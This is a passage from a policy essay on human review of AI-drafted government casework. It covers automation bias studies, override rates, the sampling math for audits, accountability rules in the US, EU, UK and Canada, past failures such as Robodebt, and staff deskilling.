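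One group of 460 decided without help from a model. The others saw grades from one of two statistical models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" model used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told these participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants showed little sign of blind trust. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore useful advice from a machine.

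The advice still changed whom participants chose. Participants working alone had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became discrimination against women with the generic model. People can therefore reject much of a tool's advice and still absorb its bias, so frequent disagreement does not prove that reviewers are correcting the tool. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which seems right. But its summary leaves out how rarely participants followed the advice, so a reader could easily think that they had obeyed it.

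The evidence is mixed on selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, showed participants a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. When the researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background, however, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a person.

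Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition can help officers reject wrong recommendations when their intuition is right, but when they make the same mistake as the tool, its recommendation only makes them more confident.

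In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about as much when they had advice from either AI model as when they had none. This is some evidence against the worry that AI advice gives people an excuse to act on prejudices they would otherwise restrain.

These experiments used scores or short recommendations, and participants had no long file to check them against. Rystrøm and colleagues warn against applying conclusions about one kind of AI system to another, and that warning applies here. Results with language models are mixed so far. Colorado's adjudicators, who knew their subject and had the claim in front of them, improved on the model's drafts. The management consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it, on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting how many mistakes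 reviewers will catch with a new tool.

### When staff disagree but don't override

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Counsellors could change the result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports from labour ministry figures that they did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. If even 5% of the computer's profiles were wrong, counsellors openly corrected at most about 12% of the mistakes.

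Staff probably accepted the computer's results to save time and avoid blame, rather than because of automation bias. They didn't trust the program. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Accepting the computer's result required no justification. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

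Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. Nationally, the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per required question. Counsellors with a daily quota at that level cannot do a serious review, regardless of their instructions.

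Counsellors did use their own judgement, but before the computer produced a result. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, and homelessness wasn't one of them. For a homeless person, some counsellors chose the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition". Some made sure the person ended up in the third profile regardless of the automated score. About a third of unemployed people received that profile, which came with almost no help and no right of appeal. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such practices as ways of working around the system without openly correcting it. The 0.58% therefore understates how much people influenced the outcome. Nobody could review much of that influence, because the record showed only an answer and a score.

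A Dutch city may have created similar incentives with Avola, a fixed-rule system that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues interviewed and held workshops with eight people from the city, its ombudsman's office and campaign groups. One campaigner suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to disagree with Avola because they were short of time and would have to justify the disagreement in a report to quality assurance staff. This was a hypothesis, and the researchers did not measure how often caseworkers overrode the tool.

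The city also couldn't have supplied an error rate, which is the figure that matters most. Its own assessment of the tool recorded none and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". That may be true of a well-tested set of rules, but de Troya and colleagues point out that staff may handle complaints one at a time and never notice that several have the same cause. Without a count of errors, a low override rate could mean that Avola is nearly always right or that caseworkers have given up challenging its output.

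Allegheny County's child-welfare staff did better with their risk score. Supervisors there have full discretion over which calls to investigate. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), an otherwise very pessimistic survey of the evidence, cites an evaluation that found staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. The county has also required written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, much as Poland required reasons, so paperwork alone does not stop people from correcting a machine. Allegheny's screeners had information from the call itself as well as the score. Polish counsellors also spoke to the people they were profiling, but for only about five minutes.

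### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of the three approaches works. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Discretion doesn't help much if people use it badly, and Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, usually to detain them, and treated Black defendants more harshly when they did so. The documents that ask for meaningful oversight don't define it, and the methods usually proposed for achieving it have a poor record. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations,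 and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

Green also concludes that a rule requiring human oversight can make a bad tool acceptable, because everyone assumes that a person will catch its mistakes. The rule also shifts blame from the officials who choose the tool to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the detective's sloppy investigative work. But police leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

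Green finds the same problem in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use the score unless it changes some decisions, and if it does, the court's assurance offers little protection.

The usual reply is that oversight fails when agencies design it badly, so they should fix the design. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of people who did correct automated systems, including child-welfare experts. The article places the experts in the UK, but they may well be the Allegheny staff, so the example is perhaps not a second success. The article also describes a new experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023) proposes in *Human Oversight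 Done Right* that the European Union's AI Act should rely on human monitoring only where it is effective.

The two sides partly agree. Green accepts that better design might help and calls this an open empirical question. Green proposes that before using a tool, an agency should have to show that the tool is appropriate and that any human oversight of it works, and then win public approval. Supporters of well-designed oversight who want mandatory tests are asking for much the same evidence.

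Green's pessimism seems most justified for predictions. A screener cannot look up whether a child will be in danger in two years, and judging the quality of a prediction may be harder than making one. But an adjudicator can check a summary of a claim against the file and, given time to read it, find the missing text message. Green's evidence also dates from before officials had language models to draft for them. His point about false security, however, applies fully to an agency that promises human review and then allows five minutes for it.

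### What better review costs

In the invented office, each percentage point added to the catch rate saves 1.16 minutes of staff time per case. A remedy that takes ten minutes per case therefore has to raise the catch rate by almost nine points to save as much time as it uses. Explaining how the tool works takes less time than most remedies, but the evidence above gives little reason to expect it to raise the catch rate much.

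A more promising remedy is to have adjudicators record a provisional decision before they see the draft. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithmic advice. It should help most with omissions, because adjudicators form their own view of the evidence before the draft can narrow it. But they have to read the file first, and the tool was supposed to shorten that reading.

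Requiring written reasons takes less staff time. Poland asked for reasons only when counsellors disagreed with the computer, so agreeing was always quicker. An agency could instead ask for a sentence on every decision, naming the document that settled it and the best evidence against it. At two minutes per case, this would take the hypothetical office about 1,670 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time post, and would need to raise the catch rate by 1.7 percentage points to justify the time. Staff could paste in stock phrases or have a language model write the sentence, so someone would have to read a sample of the reasons.

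An agency can measure the catch rate directly by planting known mistakes in some drafts, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing the rest before any decision goes out. This also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. If reviewers find 80 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. That range includes the break-even point of 78%, so the office still wouldn't know whether its tool saves time. To narrow the range to two points either side, it would need roughly 1,500 planted errors, or about 3% of its yearly caseload. The planted errors would also have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, because a test full of invented policy numbers would overstate the catch rate of reviewers who never notice omissions.

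Software can log override rates and review times at almost no cost, but both are easy to misread. If 1% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer handling 250 claims a month would change two or three, and a reviewer who reads nothing would change none. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But careful reviewers would also agree with an accurate tool most of the time, and a target for overrides would encourage staff to make pointless changes. Review times are more informative at the extremes. If someone approves a 30-page file in 40 seconds, there is clearly a problem, though the cause may be the quota rather than the reviewer.

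### How many files to decide again

Re-deciding a random sample of closed files gives the best evidence about undetected errors. A second official works from the original documents, without seeing the AI output or the first decision. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out an error rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the office needs enough faultless files to bring that chance down to 5%:

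> *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 2%, this gives 148.3, so the office needs 149 consecutive files without a mistake.

| Error rate to exclude | Faultless files needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At an hour per file, checking 149 files takes less than a tenth of one official's year. But even an office with a true error rate of 1%, well below the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing, because it can't have a mistake in any of the 149 files. It can instead plan to check 236 files and allow one error. It has to choose the rule in advance, since an office that keeps adding files until the result looks good will eventually mislead itself about its error rate.

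The second official would also get one or two of the 149 files wrong at the office's unaided error rate of 1%, so a third person has to settle any disagreement. Some disagreements have no clear answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where European discrimination law depends heavily on context and judges' intuition. Without a known correct outcome, it is hard to show that automation bias caused a reviewer's mistake. An audit should therefore count plain factual errors separately from differences of judgement.

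A sample from the whole office can also miss a mistake that the tool repeats in one type of claim. If a type makes up 2% of the caseload, only about three of the 149 files will belong to it. To rule out a 2% error rate in each of ten types, the office would need to check 149 files of each type, or 1,490 in total, and find no errors. That would take nearly one full-time post.

Checking adds less time per case at large agencies, because the required sample hardly depends on the size of the caseload. Re-deciding 149 files adds 0.18 minutes per case for an office with 50,000 claims and 1.8 minutes for one with 5,000. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so oversight costs grow more slowly than the volume of work. An agency can do this only until the model or the rules change, because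 the old sample then no longer describes the system in use.

### Matching the check to the stakes

An agency doesn't have to review every decision in the same way. Suppose that 15,000 of the invented office's 50,000 claims end in refusal, and that recording a provisional decision first adds 20 minutes per case and raises the catch rate from 80% to 95%. If the office does this for every claim, the extra reading takes about 2,170 hours a year more than it saves in later corrections, which wipes out the net gain of 2,000 hours. If it does this only for refusals, the difference is 650 hours, so the office keeps 1,350 hours of its gain. The number of people it wrongly refuses because of an undetected drafting error falls from 300 a year to 75. Avoiding each wrongful refusal takes about three hours of staff time, which seems well worth it.

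| Decision | Before it goes out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a modest payment | Look up references and compare statements with their pages | Re-decide a random sample |
| Refusing or stopping a benefit | Read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the draft | Re-decide a larger sample, including refusals that nobody appealed |
| Safety-relevant approval | Two officials reach separate conclusions from the original evidence, then use the tool to look for anything they missed | Track what happens to the people affected |

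Where officials never see the files a tool doesn't flag, as in fraud triage, the agency also needs to check a random sample of those files. Otherwise it checks only the cases that the tool selected.

Sampling is of little use for the decisions in the last row of the table. A regulator that grants ten comparable approvals a year and later finds no fault in any of them can rule out only an error rate above about 26%. Ruling out a rate above 2% would take almost 15 years of faultless decisions, and the tool would have changed many times by then. The regulator therefore has to have every file read a second time.

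## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision, and what does that require?

If the checks fail and the warehouse worker loses her claim because the summary left out her supervisor's text message, the agency is legally responsible for the refusal. The adjudicator who approved it will probably face the first questions. The language model can't answer for the decision, because it holds no office and no court can order it to remedy the mistake. Whoever does answer has to reconstruct how the agency reached its decision, which is possible only if someone kept the evidence at the time.

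### What a lawful refusal needs

Public law generally requires five things, though the details vary by country. Someone with the legal power to decide must make the decision and consider the relevant evidence. The agency must give reasons and keep a record, and the claimant must have a way to challenge the result. AI assistance can weaken each of these even when no one means to break a rule.

In Britain, the legal decision-maker is often a minister who has never seen the file. The head of the civil service explained why in a November lecture, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026). Under the Carltona principle, which comes from a 1943 Court of Appeal case, the law does not distinguish officials' decisions from ministers' decisions, and civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister. Romeo called this the core principle under which the service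 still operates. A minister is therefore as answerable for a refusal that an official wrote with a chatbot as for one written without it.

The principle covers officials, though, and applying it to software would be a stretch. For benefits, Parliament dealt with this in the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make a decision as long as an official is responsible for operating it. Where no such law exists, an adjudicator who approves every draft unread creates a legal risk, because her name is on a decision she hasn't really made. She needs enough time to read the file and the authority to reach a different result.

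The missing text message is a legal problem as well as a factual one, because a court can set aside a decision that ignores relevant evidence. Written reasons are harder to assess, because a language model can write excellent ones for a decision that someone made on other grounds or barely thought about. According to Magesh and colleagues, federal and state auditors who sample unemployment decisions each quarter check for adequate reasoning as well as correct application of the law. A good drafting tool could therefore raise an office's audit scores without improving its decisions. A better test is whether the adjudicator can explain the file at a hearing without using the tool.

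Current practice looks weakest in record-keeping. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a US federal record. Whether a summary counts as one depends partly on whether the agency relies on it in making a decision or circulates it. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. But an official who skims a summary before reading the file may not know how much she relied on it. Some of the records that AI use does create are "intermediary" records, which the agency may destroy once the next record exists. An agency might then keep the refusal letter and delete the summary behind it, leaving a judge who wanted to know what happened to the text message with no summary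 to compare with the file.

To avoid this, the agency can log the model version, the instructions, the documents the tool received, its output and the official's changes. Software can do this with little staff time, but reading the logs takes more. If 1,000 of the invented office's 50,000 claimants appealed each year and staff spent half an hour on each log, the reading would take 500 hours a year, a quarter of the office's net gain.

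Claimants also need enough information to challenge a decision. Some Dutch cities publish registers of their algorithms, and de Troya and colleagues studied one that lists 18 systems in use, including the welfare tool Avola. Avola's entry covers the laws in the tool, its data and how to complain. When city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners mapped the system together, they identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including declining performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. Rotterdam's auditors concluded that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. Registers may be more useful to the agency itself, because compiling one makes staff take stock of their tools.

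Sending the claimant the AI summary before the decision would probably help her more. She knows what happened and might notice the missing text message in a minute, while the adjudicator would need 45 minutes to read the file. Some claimants wouldn't reply, few would correct a mistake in their favour, and the replies would take time to read. Still, it is hard to think of a way to find omissions in refusals that takes less staff time.

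### The American rules on high-impact AI

In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets out what federal agencies must do about "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even when a human is in charge of the decision. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact if they meet the principal-basis test, including benefit decisions, asylum risk assessments and safety-critical functions of infrastructure.

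That test is hard to apply to a summary. The summary is hardly the principal basis for a decision if the official reads the whole file and uses the summary to refresh her memory, but it probably is if she reads nothing else. The same tool could therefore become high-impact when a backlog leads officials to read only the summaries, even if nobody changes the software.

For high-impact uses, agencies must:

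- test the tool before deployment, under conditions that reflect its expected use
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment is the most demanding item. The agency has to compare the tool's expected benefit with its existing process, set out the costs and any expected savings, and have someone who did not help develop the tool review the assessment. An official then signs to accept the risk. An agency that did all this well would have many of the figures it needs to calculate a net gain. But it is allowed to support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements, so it can comply without timing anyone's work.

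Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary as far as the law allows, and recertify the waiver every year.

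Federal agencies classified 445 of their 3,611 AI uses, or about 12%, as high-impact, according to inventory figures Caputo cites. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or returned them to development. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop.

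There were almost no waivers. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos, which it didn't class as high-impact. The small number of waivers offers limited reassurance, because an agency doesn't need one for a tool it decides isn't high-impact. The same department reclassified two Copilot tools at a laboratory as not high-impact, which may well be right for ordinary office work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed no high-impact uses. Agencies fill in these entries themselves, and a completed field doesn't show that the testing or training was any good.

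Some later policies loosen the rules further. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office advised in August that tools that help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules for high-impact uses should still apply. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver of the department's own rules needs no independent review or public notice and never expires.

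Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the September order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged, so renaming AI as "Super Intelligence" has not altered any of this. M-25-21 leaves a bigger gap for the warehouse worker, because it covers federal agencies and a state decides her claim.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU's AI Act classifies tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. An office using such a tool will have to assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is used in decisions about them. Before first using the tool, the office will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Tools that only do preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk category unless they profile people, so the status of a summary may be as debatable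 in Europe as in the United States.

These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 without changing the requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight. Transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to a timeline that the European Parliament updated this October in its *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they mostly gave Brussels more time.

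Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the European Commission puts the added cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At €50 an hour, that is about 480 to 810 hours of work. Spread over one year, this would be at most a minute per case in an office with 50,000 claims, but 6 to 10 minutes in one with 5,000. Suppliers may bear much of this cost at first, then pass it on through their prices.

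Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now automate significant decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. These safeguards apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement". They don't apply if an adjudicator considers the file, but they may if the adjudicator only clicks "approve". An office that describes its tool as assistance should therefore be able to show what its staff actually do.

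British government departments also have to publish transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, but councils don't, although they deliver most local services. Lyu and colleagues cite a survey in which 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI. Their interviewees said some council staff were secretly putting case notes into public chatbots. No transparency record or log will cover this use, and a council can't explain what a tool did if it doesn't know anyone used one.

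Canada sets stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, a department completes and publishes a questionnaire that places a system at one of four levels, from brief, reversible effects to irreversible ones. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must also approve the system's use at level three, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it at level four. The directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision. Of the four sets of rules, this seems the best fit for casework, because it requires the most oversight where a mistake would do the most harm. Its weakness is that departments answer the questionnaire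 themselves.

| Rules | When they apply | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Seven practices, with a signed acceptance of risk | Deadline passed in April; compliance uneven |
| EU: AI Act | The use is on the high-risk list | Trained overseers, logs, notice, rights assessment | Postponed to December 2027 |
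| UK: 2025 data act | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention on request | In force |
| Canada: directive | A system makes or supports a decision about a person or business | Published assessment, with duties rising over four levels | In force |

None of the four sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. An office could comply with all four and still not know whether its reviewers catch 80% of wrong drafts or 60%, which in the invented office is the difference between a small gain and a large loss.

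### Three older failures

Agencies were automating decisions long before language models, sometimes with disastrous results. Michigan's fraud system falsely accused more than 20,000 unemployment claimants, and the state seized wages and tax refunds before many people knew they had been accused. Claimants sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution. The state later settled. If correcting each accusation took 20 hours, as in the invented office, correcting 20,000 would take 400,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work for one person, not counting any compensation.

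Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to claim money back from people on benefits. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The scheme took his annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight. He appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and the government sent him a debt notice.

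Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by contacting employers. Robodebt saved them that work by leaving people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The time saved at the start was a very poor guide to the scheme's cost, because the government later refunded payments, cancelled debts and settled a class action. In 2023 a royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

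The Dutch childcare benefits affair was different, because officials took part throughout. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. A risk model that used nationality as an input helped select applications for review. Staff then applied an extremely harsh reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensating the families has required a large administrative effort.

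These cases are only partly relevant to tools that summarise and draft. Robodebt and much of Michigan's system replaced an official's judgement instead of informing it, and both turned suspicion directly into a demand for money. A caseworker who reads a bad summary can still notice that something is wrong. The Dutch affair is the closest comparison because it shows that people can work on every file and still do enormous harm if the rule they apply is wrong or a score has already made the applicant look suspicious.

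The history also shows a gap in M-25-21, whose definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The memorandum's safeguards would therefore not cover a federal scheme that averaged income as Robodebt did, but they might cover a language model that drafted letters about the debts.

### What courts ask

Most rulings on AI errors concern lawyers and litigants, so there is still little law on officials' use of AI. In an early case, *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the Federal Court reviewed an immigration refusal by an officer who had used software to assemble the information. The judge held that the outcome depended on whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether the officer had used AI. On that approach, an official can't excuse an unreasonable decision by blaming a tool, and a claimant doesn't win merely by showing that the official used one.

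Judges provide the clearest recent examples of officials signing unreliable drafts. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order that relied on two nonexistent cases. A lawyer for one side had apparently drafted the order, probably with AI. The same year, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors. An intern in one court and a law clerk in the other had used AI tools, and both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

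Courts will probably correct invented sources far more reliably than omissions, which is another reason to keep the summary.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. In Elish's account, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This fits one of Green's examples well, in which a police chief in Detroit blamed a detective for a false facial recognition match.

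An adjudicator with a short time limit and a persuasive draft is in much the same position. Her signature shows who approved the refusal, but not who bought the tool, ignored its error rate or set the time limit. M-25-21 helps somewhat, because a named official must sign to accept the risk, and OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. Agencies could also have the manager who sets the workload certify that staff have time to check the drafts. That would make it easy to identify who was responsible if an error got through because nobody had time to read the file.

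Staff cuts make human oversight harder to maintain. In October, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the agency no longer had the resources, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He was talking mainly about agents in computer networks, and wanted them to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring. He may be right about that kind of work, but a lack of resources would be a bad argument for dropping human review of benefit refusals. An agency without the resources for real review should at least say so, because pretending otherwise leaves a junior employee answerable for decisions she had no chance to check.

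Contractors may also be blamed. A contractor usually answers to the agency under its contract, and the agency answers to the claimant. Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report with invented references, but a similar refund would not help a worker who had lost her benefits. OMB recommends contract terms on monitoring and performance. Agencies without access to a model's code must still test it, for example by submitting queries and examining the answers.

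Small agencies may struggle to get better terms. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said councils were somewhat "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that European agencies can also take on a supplier's duties if they substantially modify a system they bought or repurpose it for a high-risk use. A benefit office that bought a general writing assistant and used it to score claimants could take on the legal duties of the company that built it.

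### Could AI make agencies easier to scrutinise?

Caputo is more hopeful. In Caputo's account, modern government needs experts to handle complex problems, but their expertise makes its decisions hard for outsiders to follow. Courts and legislatures have responded by demanding more procedure, which has made government slower without making it much clearer. US regulators took three years to revise one number in an air quality standard, received 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Almost nobody can read all that, but an AI tool can search it, translate the technical parts and pick out the assumptions the result depends on. This would make oversight easier without requiring agencies to become simpler.

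Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that amount to changing the rule a system applies, and those updates would need a proper legal process. If an update made the invented office's tool treat every unexplained absence as a resignation, for example, the trigger should stop the office from introducing it as routine maintenance. Finally, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

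Elish and Caputo are partly describing different problems. Caputo distinguishes understanding a decision from identifying who is responsible for it, and AI looks much more useful for the first. A tool could compare 50,000 refusals with their files and find a pattern that no appeal judge would see, but it could not make a department admit that its time limits caused the pattern. Blame tends to fall on the person whose name is on the form, so the outcome Elish describes requires no effort, whereas Caputo's depends on agencies keeping records they may currently be free to destroy.

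An audit of the kind Caputo proposes can show that an office gets 98% of its decisions right, but the warehouse worker's case may still be among the 2% it gets wrong. Courts could reasonably defer to the audit when someone challenges the use of the tool in general, but a judge hearing the worker's appeal would still have to read the text message in her file.

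## What happens to the skill of the staff?

An adjudicator who notices that a summary lacks the supervisor's text message probably does so because she has read hundreds of files on disputed dismissals and knows what they usually contain. If a tool reads the files for her, she may slowly lose that knowledge, and new colleagues may never acquire it. The share of errors that reviewers catch would then fall, and the hypothetical benefit office saves time only while that share stays above about 78%.

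An office can lose skill in three ways. Experienced staff fall out of practice, new staff never learn a task that the tool already does, and the people who know why the rules exist leave. All three happened at an accounting firm in northern Europe that Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

### Seven years of automatic accounts

In 2008 the firm bought software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants have to calculate how much value each asset loses every year. In that country, company accounts and tax follow different rules, so someone also has to track the difference between the two figures. The software did all this correctly and produced a finished tax report. The accountants gradually stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them.

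In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that couldn't do this job. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. The accountants hadn't fully realised that the old software recorded the gap between the two figures, so nobody had recorded it since the switch.

One accountant with 15 years at the firm was no longer sure how to do the task. Two others had joined around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points. One of them recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software seemed to handle everything. The firm had relied on a single employee to keep up with the rules and teach the others. That employee disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

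The firm had to call in the software company's consultants to correct the accounts. It then made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the size of the loss is unknown. The researchers had come to study automation in accounting more generally and discovered the loss of skill during their first interviews. A single firm can't show how common the problem is, but this case shows that a tool can cause trouble without making mistakes. People stopped paying attention because the software was extremely reliable, and the accountants rarely used the function that explained its calculations.

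The accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024). He may be right, since seven years of savings could outweigh two years of difficulty, but the study doesn't quantify either.

### Harder work with less practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over if something went wrong. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator therefore steps in only when something unusual has happened and the job demands more skill than normal. By then, the operator has spent months watching the machine and is out of practice.

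Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for practice, because people learn this kind of work by making decisions and seeing the results. The first automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

In a benefit office, an AI tool drafts decisions well for easy claims, which leaves adjudicators with the claims in which two accounts conflict or the law has just changed. Adjudicators used to learn to handle these harder claims by first deciding a few hundred easy ones. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

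A chemical plant operator may have only minutes to react, while an adjudicator who feels unsure has time to reread the file or ask a colleague. That time helps only if she notices that something is wrong, and the accountants didn't notice until the tax agency wrote to them.

### What happened to experienced doctors

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used it in some examinations and not in others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

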